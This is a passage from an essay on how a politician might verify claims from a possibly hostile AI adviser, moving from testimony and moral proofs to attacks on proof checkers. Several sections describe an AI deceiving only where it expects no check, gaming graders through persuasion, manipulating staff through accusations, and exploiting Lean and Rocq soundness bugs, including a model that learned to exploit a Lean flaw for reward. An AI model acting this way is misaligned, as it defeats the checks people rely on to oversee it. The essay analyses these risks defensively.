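The argument from testimony defeats a rule that covers every source, but it is much weaker against one that covers only new claims from suspect sources, because even the strongest defenders of testimony allow for suspicion. Non-reductionists such as Coady hold that people have a right to believe what they are told unless they have good reason to think that a particular statement is false or unreliable. Knowing that an adviser can argue equally well for anything, and might want to, is such a reason. Reductionists who ask for evidence about each speaker on each occasion would reach the same conclusion sooner. Hardwig also lets a layperson refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome or may be lying. He thinks such doubts matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the expert's arguments.

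The narrower rule therefore holds in principle, provided that the politician can tell which sources are suspect. Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that who is speaking counts as evidence when nobody can check a claim directly. For example, a conservative institute that argues for a carbon tax may annoy its own supporters, and its willingness to do so is a reason to take it more seriously. But he warns that an apparent sacrifice can be a tactic. Guides to persuasion advise speakers to begin by admitting a weakness because audiences then tend to think they are honest.

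Asking an AI system to judge sources is also unreliable, because its rating of an argument can depend on whose name is attached. In a test that Loi reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of short policy arguments from 0 to 1. It gave one national-security argument 0.64 when the text was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when the same text was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. A civil-rights argument scored about the same under either name (0.72 and 0.74). One likely explanation is that the model judged it unlikely that CODEPINK would make the first argument and lowered the score for that reason. If so, a politician who wanted to know how good the argument was would have received a score that partly reflected whether the attribution was believable.

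The larger difficulty is deciding which sources to suspect. The politician's staff draft memos with AI, journalists research articles with it, and constituents write letters with it. If the politician suspects all of these, the rule soon covers most of what arrives, and Hardwig's objection applies again. If the politician suspects only the adviser, the same claims arrive by other routes. So the narrower rule works only while enough sources remain that the persuader hasn't reached, such as a colleague who was in the room or records printed before the adviser arrived. Keeping some of these sources would probably help the politician more than any refinement of the rule.

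### Old errors

A rule that applies only to new claims leaves old ones unchecked. Suppose an engineer told the politician ten years ago that a flood wall would hold, and the AI adviser now says that it won't. Neither statement has passed a check. Under the rule, the politician would still give the engineer's statement full weight and disregard the adviser's, only because the engineer spoke first.

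The number of errors left uncorrected depends on how many of the politician's existing beliefs are wrong and how many of those can be checked. If the politician holds 500 beliefs that matter to the job, 50 are false, and only a fifth of those 50 can be suitably checked, the adviser could correct about ten. The other 40 would remain until a trusted person happened to correct them, however well the adviser argued.

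Starting again from nothing, as Descartes tried to do, would remove the old errors along with nearly everything else. A more practical remedy is to test old beliefs as well as new ones. The politician could pay for checks on the beliefs that would do the most damage if they were false, beginning with the flood wall. The politician could also check 30 randomly chosen beliefs from among the checkable ones. If six were wrong, about a fifth of the other checkable beliefs would probably be wrong too, and the politician would know that protecting existing opinions had preserved many errors. Neither method can test beliefs about loyalty or the causes of recessions. For those, the politician can at least write down where each belief came from, and treat the ones that came from the adviser as new.

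### The cost of waiting

Checking also takes time, and a rival may not wait for it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, computing power lowers the cost of having AI do a task, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. They suggest that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code were the first AI products to become popular partly because users could judge the output in seconds. As AI takes on longer tasks, more of its work becomes cheap to produce but too expensive to verify, which gives companies a reason to use it unverified.

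That reason can be very strong. Suppose two companies get a recommendation each day from the same AI adviser, which is right 99% of the time, and acting on a good recommendation earns $1 million. One company acts on each recommendation at once, while the other spends five days checking each one before it takes up the next. After 100 days, the trusting company has acted on about 99 good recommendations and one bad one, and the careful company has acted on about 20 good ones. The trusting company is ahead unless the bad recommendation costs it more than about $79 million.

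If the bad recommendation does $200 million of damage but three-quarters of it falls on other people, the trusting company loses $50 million and still comes out $49 million ahead, compared with $20 million for its careful rival. Counting everyone's losses, its 100 days of trust produce a net loss of $101 million. Catalini and colleagues call such damage a "Trojan Horse" externality and want the law to make companies pay for it. They also expect the supply of competent human checkers to shrink, because AI is taking over the junior work from which people learn to check.

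The model is theoretical, and the example assumes that errors are accidents. A hostile adviser would choose its one lie to do as much harm as possible, so being right 99% of the time would not make it much safer to trust. Still, the trusting company might do well for years before the lie came, and the careful one might have gone out of business by then. Anyone who follows the rule when others don't will probably have to save the slow checks for decisions that could do serious damage and accept some mistakes on the rest. An industry or government could go further by requiring everyone to check, so that nobody gains by skipping it.

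### Acting on a claim without believing it

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's 1992 distinction between belief and acceptance might reduce both the delay and the danger. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, while to accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think, "whether or not one feels it to be true". Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, gives the example of an American football captain who has to position the defence before the other side moves. The captain thinks one play is the most likely and, without feeling sure of it, arranges the players as if it were coming.

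People can't simply choose what they believe, though they can choose what they accept. Alston says he couldn't make himself believe that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, because he wouldn't know "what button to push". A listener trying to follow the verification rule may likewise be unable to stop believing a brilliant argument. Flamini (2024), in *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance*, imagines a detective who hates a certain politician and believes, because of the press, that he is a murderer. She knows that her feelings shouldn't guide the case, so she refuses to use his guilt as a premise, follows up all the evidence, and discovers that his wife did it. A listener could treat a persuader's conclusions in the same way. That would be easier than ignoring an argument completely, but it would still take effort, since Alston thinks that believing a claim includes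 a tendency to reason from it.

A person can also accept an unchecked claim, in the sense of acting on it, without believing it. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings even if they are fairly sure it is false. Whether leaving is wise depends largely on whether they can go back.

Suppose the adviser warns that a busy bridge will collapse within two weeks. Engineers can check this, but their inspection will take the full two weeks. Closing the bridge for those two weeks costs $2 million. Demolishing and replacing it costs $300 million. A collapse under traffic would cost $1 billion, counting the lives lost and a new bridge. If the politician closes the bridge and it collapses, the state still has to pay for the new one.

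| Probability that the adviser is right | Expected cost of leaving it open | Closing it and inspecting | Demolishing it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.1 million | $2 million | $300 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $5 million | $300 million |
| 50% | $500 million | $152 million | $300 million |
| 99% | $990 million | $299 million | $300 million |

The politician can reverse a closure by reopening the bridge, and closing it is worthwhile once the probability of collapse passes about 1 in 350. But acceptance still requires some belief, because the politician has to think the warning has at least a small chance of being right. If the politician put the chance of collapse at 1 in 10,000 before the warning, and the warning doesn't change that estimate, closing the bridge wastes money. The politician can estimate the chance that a warning is right, without judging the adviser's argument,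 by checking how often its past warnings proved correct. If more than 1 in 350 did, a standing policy of closing bridges whenever the adviser warns of collapse would pay for itself.

Demolition is irreversible, so even a politician who is 99% convinced that the bridge is about to fall should close it and wait for the engineers. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that it can be reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. The politician can therefore accept the warning when deciding whether to close the bridge, but not when deciding whether to demolish it. This avoids a problem that Cohen's all-or-nothing view of acceptance might seem to create, that anyone who accepts that the bridge is about to fall must also be ready to demolish it.

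Sometimes no temporary measure is available. If the politician could only demolish the bridge or leave it open, demolition would be the better choice above a probability of 30%. A politician who followed the rule would keep the probability at 1 in 10,000 and leave the bridge open, and people would die if the adviser was telling the truth. A persuader that wanted the bridge gone would therefore try to convince the politician that there was no time to inspect it. The politician should treat "there is no time" as another claim to check, perhaps by asking the engineers how quickly they could examine the part that the adviser says is failing.

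Reversible actions also give a persuader some power. If the politician closes a bridge whenever the adviser warns about it, the adviser could close one on election day even if nobody believed the warning. But every inspection would show whether the warning was right, so the politician could announce beforehand that the policy will end after, say, three false alarms. The accusation against the aide has no such safeguard. If the politician responds to such accusations by shutting the accused person out of meetings for a month, the adviser can have this done to any member of staff, and nobody may ever learn that the charge was false.

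The politician could instead take a precaution that treats everyone alike, such as giving each member of staff a slightly different copy of the next confidential memo and waiting to see whether one reaches the press. This does the aide no harm if the accusation is false. But the politician would have to prepare the copies by hand and keep the list of who received which copy on paper, because an adviser that knew which copy was the aide's could leak that one.

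## Moral and philosophical beliefs

Suppose the adviser urges the politician to ban cages for laying hens. No proof, track record or experiment can show that such a ban would be right. But a moral judgement usually combines several claims, and the verification rule can deal with some of them separately. In a state whose farms keep 2 million hens in cages, the adviser's case might look like this:

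| Claim | Kind | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Caged hens break more bones than hens in barns. | Factual | Demonstration: independent researchers can keep hens both ways and count the fractures. |
| A ban would cost shoppers no more than $20 million a year. | Factual | Track record: a forecaster with good scores on food prices can estimate the cost. |
| Hens suffer when they break bones. | Factual | Partial: an experiment can show whether injured hens choose feed containing a painkiller, but not what they feel. |
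| Sparing a hen a year in a cage is worth at least $10. | Evaluative | None |
| The state should ban a farming practice if preventing the harm is worth at least what the ban costs. | Evaluative | None |
| If all of this is true, the state should ban cages. | Logical | Machine-checked proof |

The $10 is the cost of the ban divided by the number of hens, or about 3 cents an egg if a hen lays 300 eggs a year. Someone who values sparing a hen at $15 and someone who values it at $500 can both support the ban, so the politician doesn't need an exact figure. The other evaluative claim, that the state should force farmers to spare the hens, is easier to overlook. A libertarian might reject it while agreeing that sparing each hen is worth $10.

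Splitting the judgement also makes it harder for the adviser to pass off a moral claim as a fact. "Cages are cruel" sounds like a description of cages, but it combines the claim that caged hens suffer with the claim that it is wrong to make them suffer in this way. The politician can ask researchers about the suffering and treat the rest as a moral claim.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the change. Philosophers usually take him to mean that factual premises alone never entail a moral conclusion. If the politician deletes the two evaluative claims from the table, a proof assistant will reject any attempt to prove the conclusion from the remaining claims.

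The logician Arthur Prior pointed out apparent exceptions in 1960. Any statement entails the same statement with "or" and another claim added, so "caged hens break more bones" entails "caged hens break more bones or the state should ban cages", which looks like a moral conclusion. The usual reply is that the moral half is irrelevant to the inference's validity, because the inference would be just as valid if it ended "or the state should subsidise cages".

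*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) describes a translation of Kant's central moral principle into Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The principle roughly forbids acting on a rule that one couldn't will everyone to follow. A program that searches for counterexamples showed that the principle didn't follow from the underlying logic, even though logicians had designed that logic for reasoning about obligations. The principle therefore had to be assumed as an axiom rather than proved. The proof that lying is wrong also needed a definition of lying and an assumption about trust.

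The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim a right to the freedom and well-being that action requires and, to be consistent, must grant everyone else the same right. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reports that when researchers encoded this argument in the proof assistant Isabelle, automated provers helped to reveal hidden issues in it.

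A politician who can't follow the philosophy can still look through a proof's assumptions for moral ones, but has to read the definitions too, because a moral claim can be hidden there. For example, if an adviser defined "should be banned" as "breaks more bones than the alternative", the proof checker would accept a proof that something should be banned from factual assumptions alone.

Moral realists think that a claim like "sparing a hen a year in a cage is worth at least $10" is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, the rule may stop the politician from accepting a truth that cannot be checked. Some realists identify moral properties with natural ones, as chemists identify water with H₂O. If goodness is well-being, for example, researchers could measure how much good a ban does. But people would first have to accept that goodness is well-being, and it is hard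 to see what experiment could establish that.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of people's attitudes. J. L. Mackie thought that people who make moral claims mean to state such facts, and that their claims are false because no such facts exist. Ayer, in keeping with his verification principle, thought that moral claims express feelings. Others think that moral claims can be true, but their truth depends on people's attitudes, such as what someone would value after full reflection.

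The verification rule restricts only changes of belief. If approving of a ban is a feeling, as on Ayer's view, a persuader could change it without the rule applying. The politician should therefore apply the rule to moral attitudes as well, whichever theory is right. The view that morality depends on reflection is more promising, because someone might be able to predict what a person would conclude after reflecting.

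### An impossibility theorem, axiom by axiom

Proof can also show that beliefs that each seem obvious cannot all be true. The best-known examples in ethics come from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. A similar question arises for hens, because a ban that makes eggs more expensive will probably mean fewer hens ever live.

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described the Repugnant Conclusion. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) defines it as the claim that, for any population in which everyone has an equally excellent life, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. Arrhenius has published a series of theorems showing that conclusions like this are very hard to avoid. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (Thomas) gives short proofs of six of them, one of which needs only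 three axioms. Let 0 stand for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, 1 to 3 for lives barely worth living, and 100 for an excellent life.

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the population with the higher level is better.
- Dominance Addition: making everyone who already exists better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make things worse.
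- Inequality Aversion: if some people are well off and enough others are worse off, it is at least as good for everyone to have any given level in between.

The proof starts with 1 million people at level 100.

1. Raise them all to 101 and add a large number of people at level 1. By Dominance Addition, the result is at least as good as the original population.
2. Put everyone at level 2. By Inequality Aversion, this is at least as good again, provided that step 1 added enough people.
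3. Raise everyone to level 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, this is better.

The final population, in which every life is barely worth living, is therefore better than 1 million people with excellent lives. For someone who simply adds up welfare, adding 99 million people in step 1 is enough, because the total is then 200 million both before and after step 2. Someone who cares more about excellent lives might require a trillion added people, and the proof would still work. The proof also assumes transitivity, so if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

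The proof shows that nobody can consistently keep all of these assumptions and reject the Repugnant Conclusion. It doesn't show which to give up, and every choice has a drawback.

| Choice | Who might make it | What they then have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Reject Dominance Addition | People who judge a population by its average welfare | Making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living can make things worse. |
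| Reject Inequality Aversion | People who think excellent lives have a special value | A loss to a few very fortunate people can outweigh gains to any number of others. |
| Reject transitivity | The philosopher Larry Temkin | "Better than" can run in a circle. |
| Accept the conclusion | People who judge a population by its total welfare | Enough lives barely worth living are better than a million excellent ones. |

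Computers can help explore these choices. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) encodes a simplified version of Parfit's argument in Isabelle and uses it to test the proposal to drop transitivity. But no program can determine whether a circular ranking is worse than the Repugnant Conclusion.

The proof limits how confident a person can be in the assumptions while doubting the conclusion. Suppose the politician is 90% confident in each of the three axioms and in transitivity. The chance that at least one of them is false is then at most 40%, so the politician should be at least 60% confident in the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who is 95% sure that the conclusion is false must have doubts about the four assumptions that add up to at least 95%, or about 24% each on average. The proof leaves people free to accept the conclusion or reject an assumption, and a persuader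 could exploit this freedom by getting the politician to agree to each axiom before mentioning the conclusion, or by starting with the conclusion to discredit an axiom.

Because some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, Arrhenius also aimed at a worse one. Under the Very Repugnant Conclusion, a population can be better than one full of excellent lives even if it contains any number of people in torment, as long as it also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Judging populations by total welfare leads to this too. His 2011 theorem keeps Egalitarian Dominance and adds four conditions, which he considers more compelling than those in earlier theorems:

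- Raising enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones can make up for a slight loss to one person.
- Raising enough worse-off people can make up for a slight loss to one better-off person, if they all end up equal.
- There is some number of people in torment such that adding them is no better than adding any number of people with lives worth living.
- Whatever population already exists, adding some group with excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of people in torment together with any number whose lives are barely worth living.

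Arrhenius concluded that no ranking of populations satisfies all five of his conditions. In 2016, Thomas found a mistake in the proof, a step that a proof assistant would have rejected, and could repair it only by slightly weakening the result.

A valid proof can also become less persuasive if people come to doubt an axiom. Inequality Aversion seems plausible partly because a series of tiny steps appears to lead from an excellent life down to a drab one. Some philosophers deny that it does, and think that no number of drab lives could outweigh an excellent one. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* tries to rule out this objection by bringing in risk. In a discussion of the paper, the economist Dean Spears proposed that philosophers stop treating the Repugnant Conclusion as something a satisfactory theory must avoid. The paper's author agreed that a theory could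 imply it and still be satisfactory. So people who accept the same proofs can still disagree about whether the result is a problem.

A politician may not have to choose between rival moral theories, because they sometimes recommend the same policy. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears suggest in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that this may be true of climate change.

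### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing assumption

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to give more positive guidance. It concerns a fixed group of people and a planner who ranks policies for them, including policies with uncertain results. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the planner's do too. It also assumes that the planner prefers a policy if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and is indifferent if everyone else is. The planner must then rank policies by a weighted sum:

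W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is person i's expected utility, and aᵢ is the weight the planner gives that person. If two policies give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the planner must be too. The planner's ranking therefore depends only on the list of expected utilities. Tossing a coin to choose between two policies gives each person the average of their expected utilities under the two policies, and the planner's expected utility is averaged in the same way. Only a weighted sum, plus possibly a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, always averages like this.

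Suppose Ann and Ben need the same kidney equally badly. Giving it to Ann produces utilities of 1 and 0, while tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5. A planner who adds these up with equal weights gets 1 either way, and so must consider the coin toss no better than choosing Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is fairer. Anyone who agrees can reject the assumption that the planner's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms.

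The writer Michael Dickens listed Harsanyi's theorem among important proofs in moral philosophy without mentioning this assumption about the planner, and a commenter pointed out that the theorem needs it. The omission was innocent, but an adviser could leave out the most disputed premise on purpose. A formal statement would have to include it. Even the full theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be, or whether a hen should get one.

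### AI-written proofs in ethics

In April 2026 Dickens tried using AI to find new theorems of this kind. The mathematics is usually simple, he argued, and the hard part is finding a set of axioms that leads somewhere surprising, so an AI system that can try many combinations might do well. He ran three sessions with Claude and gave it different guidance each time. It produced three results:

- Being uncertain about which moral theory is right doesn't offer a way around Arrhenius's theorem. Dickens thought this somewhat interesting but intuitively obvious.
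- A system of values that cares about both total welfare and the worst individual complaints must either violate transitivity or collapse into a single scale. The definition of reducing complaints did all the work, so he considered this result uninteresting.
- Five reasonable rules for a well-behaved AI agent cannot all hold. This was a trivial special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970.

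Commenters were harsher. The proof about moral uncertainty introduced an axiom called Agreement and never used it. Claude nearly admitted this, then argued that the axiom mattered, and finally conceded that it didn't. Another formal statement contained an "e.g." and a condition that any two populations would meet. One commenter called AI models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy given how good they are at mathematics, and suggested that their training data contains little bad mathematical reasoning but a huge amount of bad philosophical reasoning.

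Three quick attempts are weak evidence, and AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems since then. A proof assistant would also have caught some of these faults, because a formal statement can't contain "e.g." and Lean can warn about assumptions that a proof doesn't use. But it would not have shown that a theorem was obvious or that Sen had already proved something more general, so someone still has to judge whether a valid theorem is worth knowing.

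### Forecasting what a person would conclude

The politician could replace the question "Are cages wrong?" with "What would I think about cages after a year of visiting farms and hearing the best arguments on both sides?" A forecaster can answer with only a probability, which leaves less room for persuasion. To establish forecasters' track records, a scoring body could collect sealed forecasts on many moral questions, ask several hundred randomly chosen people to spend a year studying each one, and compare the forecasts with their conclusions.

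Checking moral claims is most useful if moral truth depends on people's considered attitudes. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog says that AI would find such truths easier to discover, because what people would care about in hypothetical circumstances can be verified. The blogger adds that no check can establish whether morality does depend on attitudes. Moral realists will object that a person can reflect for a year and still be wrong.

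A good record of forecasting what people conclude after one year is also only modest evidence of skill at forecasting what they would conclude after fifty, or after correcting every mistake in their reasoning, and nobody can check those forecasts.

People's conclusions might also depend on how they reflect. Suppose half of the participants hear the case for a ban first and the other half hear the case against it first. If 62% of one group and 60% of the other end up supporting the ban, the order hardly matters. If the figures are 75% and 40%, there may be no single answer to what people would conclude, and whoever sets the order largely determines the result. The adviser should therefore have no part in preparing the materials, since it could otherwise make its own forecasts come true.

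### Trusting the best reasoners on checkable questions

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a proposal from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which developers would train several superintelligent AI systems to reason in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general principles even when they fit the data less well. The developers would test the systems on checkable questions in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask the most accurate systems about ethics and other uncheckable subjects, and trust their answers.

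The case for the plan is that many mistakes in ethics have causes that also produce mistakes elsewhere. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers. A system with this bias would probably do badly on checkable estimates, so the tests would tend to eliminate it before anyone asked it about the suffering of 2 million hens. Humans are also a precedent. Evolution selected them for reproduction, not philosophy, yet the general intelligence that resulted lets them make some progress on philosophical questions.

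The main objection, which the post also discusses, is that good reasoning on checkable questions may not be enough for ethics. Success in science may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may require starting with the right intuitions. A system that starts with the wrong ones could reason its way to a consistent set of false beliefs. Suppose five systems tie for the best score. Three give a hen's pain the same moral weight as equal pain in a human, and two give it almost none. The scores are no basis for choosing between these views, because no question in mathematics or forecasting depends on which is right.

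Agreement about ethics among systems that reason very differently would be better evidence, though they may all have learned the same mistakes from the same human writing. A deceptive system could also answer honestly wherever it expects a check and lie elsewhere. Bentham's Bulldog still calls the plan arguably the most promising one, and estimates a chance of about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, by whatever method.

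### Judgement where nothing can be checked

There is some evidence on whether skill carries over. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes three tests of the kind of argument used in philosophy, where practical feedback is rare. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 critiques of positions in subjects such as ethics and decision theory, each rated by experts. AI models' scores on it align well with their general capabilities, which is encouraging for Shulman's plan. But the test measures agreement with experts, and nobody can check whether the experts are right.

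In *TASTE*, a test of research judgement, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers read each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Researchers who felt strongly confident after a discussion agreed with people outside it 68% of the time. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one of these confident researchers saw a clear difference, and other researchers agreed with that researcher's choice an estimated 77% of the time.

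The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs of proposals, and the worst on about 41%. If all 19 had guessed at random on 92 independent pairs, the best would typically have scored about 60% and the worst about 40%, so the scores alone are little evidence that any of the models can do the task. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which suggests it may have some skill. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points.

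The comparison between the researchers and the models was not quite even. A reader commenting on *TASTE* pointed out that only the researchers had discussed their judgements, and one of the test's creators agreed that "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage" would be a fairer description of the winners. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Baig and colleagues attributed 21% of the researchers' disagreements to differences in values, such as how they weighed importance, novelty and practicality, and another 17% to somebody misreading the proposal.

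AI models do better on questions that experiments can settle. On *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement about experiments, the best model beat the human expert baseline. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Choosing research questions is very different from ethics, and these tests are new, but they suggest that a system could score very well on checkable questions and have much poorer judgement on the rest.

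### Training AI on philosophers' approval

Another way to improve AI's philosophical judgement is to have philosophers grade its arguments. Bentham's Bulldog proposes repeating this process, with philosophers helping to produce AI systems slightly better than themselves and those systems grading the next generation. This relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. The graders would reward skilful reasoning whether or not they agreed with the conclusion.

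Dickens worries that this would train AI to persuade philosophers rather than to be right. Suppose philosophers approve 60% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones when both are plainly written, but approve 80% of brilliantly written arguments, sound or not. A system that writes plainly and is right 80% of the time would win approval 54% of the time, while one that writes brilliantly and is right half the time would win it 80% of the time, so training would favour the second. An AI could become dangerously persuasive this way and lead people into a disastrous moral mistake without meaning to deceive them.

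In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six AI models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on work published up to 2025, and experts compared some of them with papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals were closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

Dickens suggests penalising an AI system whenever it convinces its graders of something provably wrong. He doubts this would work, but hopes there is some way to make AI better at being right than at being convincing. His method could use only questions with provable answers, so it too depends on the system applying what it learns to ethics. The system might instead learn to be careful only when a proof is possible.

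### Taking moral beliefs on someone's word

If nobody can check a moral claim, a politician might consider accepting it on testimony. Philosophers disagree about whether people should ever do this. Suppose a colleague says that eating eggs from caged hens is wrong and, when asked why, replies only that a friend said so. Many people find this stranger than relying on a friend for train times.

Alison Hills argues that people should aim to understand why something is wrong, which lets them explain it, recognise similar cases and act for the right reasons. Someone else's word can't give them that understanding. Defenders of moral testimony, such as Paulina Sliwa, reply that people sensibly rely on moral advice all the time. For example, a manager who tends not to notice sexist remarks may do well to trust a colleague who does. Defenders can explain the strangeness of the egg case by the difficulty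 of telling who is a moral expert, since no event confirms a moral adviser's judgement the way an eclipse confirms an astronomer's prediction.

Both views are hard for a politician to apply when the adviser is a superhuman persuader. Hills would want the politician to work through the reasons, but the adviser's reasons will seem compelling whether or not they are good. Sliwa would let the politician trust a reliable moral adviser, but nobody can measure how reliable this one is on moral questions. The politician can still accept facts and proofs from the adviser if they pass checks, and then discuss what matters with people the adviser hasn't influenced.

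This keeps others from manipulating the politician's values, but also from improving them. A British member of parliament who applied the rule to abolitionists in 1780 could have checked their figures for deaths on slave ships, but if he had thought those deaths didn't matter, no check would have changed his mind.

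## Attacks on the verifiers

If the politician believes only what passes a check, a dishonest adviser gains nothing by arguing better, but it still gains by getting a false claim through the check. That may help it more than a good argument would, because careful listeners discount arguments but accept checked claims almost without reservation, and everyone else who relies on the same verifier accepts them too. The adviser could exploit a bug in a proof checker, corrupt a scoring body or invent a laboratory's data. If the verifier is a person, the adviser could persuade them.

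### Trying until something passes

Suppose a proof checker wrongly accepts one false proof in 10,000. If the adviser submits a single proof, a pass can multiply the odds on its claim by as much as 10,000. But an AI system can write 10,000 false proofs and show the politician only one that passed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

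A pass now multiplies the odds by at most about 1.6, although the politician sees the same proof and the same verdict.

A second checker greatly reduces the risk if its faults are independent of the first's. It then accepts only one in 10,000 of the false proofs that get past the first checker, and an attacker's chance of success in 10,000 attempts falls to about 0.01%. The benefit shrinks quickly if the two checkers share faults.

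| Share of the first checker's errors that the second repeats | Chance that a false proof passes both in 10,000 attempts | In 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent faults) | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 10% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100% (identical faults) | 63% | over 99.9% |

A real checker normally gives the same verdict on the same proof every time, so resubmitting a rejected proof is pointless, while a proof that exploits a bug keeps passing until someone fixes the bug. The figures apply to the search for such a bug. The audience can't easily limit that search, because anyone can download Lean and test proofs in private.

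Training an AI model can amount to a search for flaws in the verifier, even if nobody intends it. Developers often reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, discussed a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had learned to exploit a flaw in Lean, using ordinary commands that didn't look especially suspicious. He explained that the model tries millions of things and learns to repeat whatever earns the reward, so it doesn't need a devious plan. He called for an official tool that would compare an untrusted proof with a trusted statement of the theorem, as comparator now does.

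### The proof-assistant bugs of 2026

Lean long had a better soundness record than Rocq, an older proof assistant called Coq until 2025. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) mentions periodic news of unsoundness in Coq, but reports that nobody had found a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, in its entire release history. Coq's own list of critical bugs goes back to version 8.0 and has a section for unfixed bugs.

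In March 2026 an AI model helped to find seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Public databases of software flaws describe two Rocq bugs that let someone prove a contradiction, from which every other statement follows. The one in VulnCheck allowed a definition that never finishes computing to pass as one that does. It arrived with Coq 8.20 in 2024 and remained until Rocq 9.2.0. The other, listed by OSV in August as *CVE-2026-72714*, had no fix at the time. Neither bug needed an extra axiom, so a reader who inspected the proof's list of assumptions would have found nothing wrong.

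Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a fix came out on 22 July. An attacker could exploit the bug only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks would also have worked. The bug did not affect people who checked proofs with comparator.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was false. Kumar, who had helped to write a rival checker, wasn't seriously trying to fool anyone. People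 who reviewed the code could see the cheat.

A week later Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. The part of Lean that people normally use does make this check, but an attacker can send a definition straight to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. This bug was more serious than Hulin's, because it could also let a false proof past comparator.

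The developers then looked for more mistakes in the kernel and found some using a cybersecurity AI system lent by OpenAI. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists twelve kernel changes. Several only made the kernel more robust, but one fixed another bug that could make comparator accept a false proof unless the user also ran an external checker.

In September the security company Trail of Bits reported a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that was a few lines long. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the fault to one of Lean's text-handling functions, not the kernel. The function gave one answer according to its logical definition and another when compiled to run faster, so anyone who used both answers could derive a contradiction. The company found the mismatch while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6.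 Lean's developers merged a fix for the most urgent part about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days. A careful reader could have spotted the problem without the fix, because the proof's list of axioms showed a fourth entry besides Lean's standard three.

These response times are impressive, but they are measured from the report of a bug, not from the day the bug appeared, and they depend on somebody reporting it. Kumar used his bug on a famous conjecture, where a false proof was bound to attract experts. A hostile claimant would keep the bug secret and use it to prove something that people already half expected to be true.

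### How much a second checker adds

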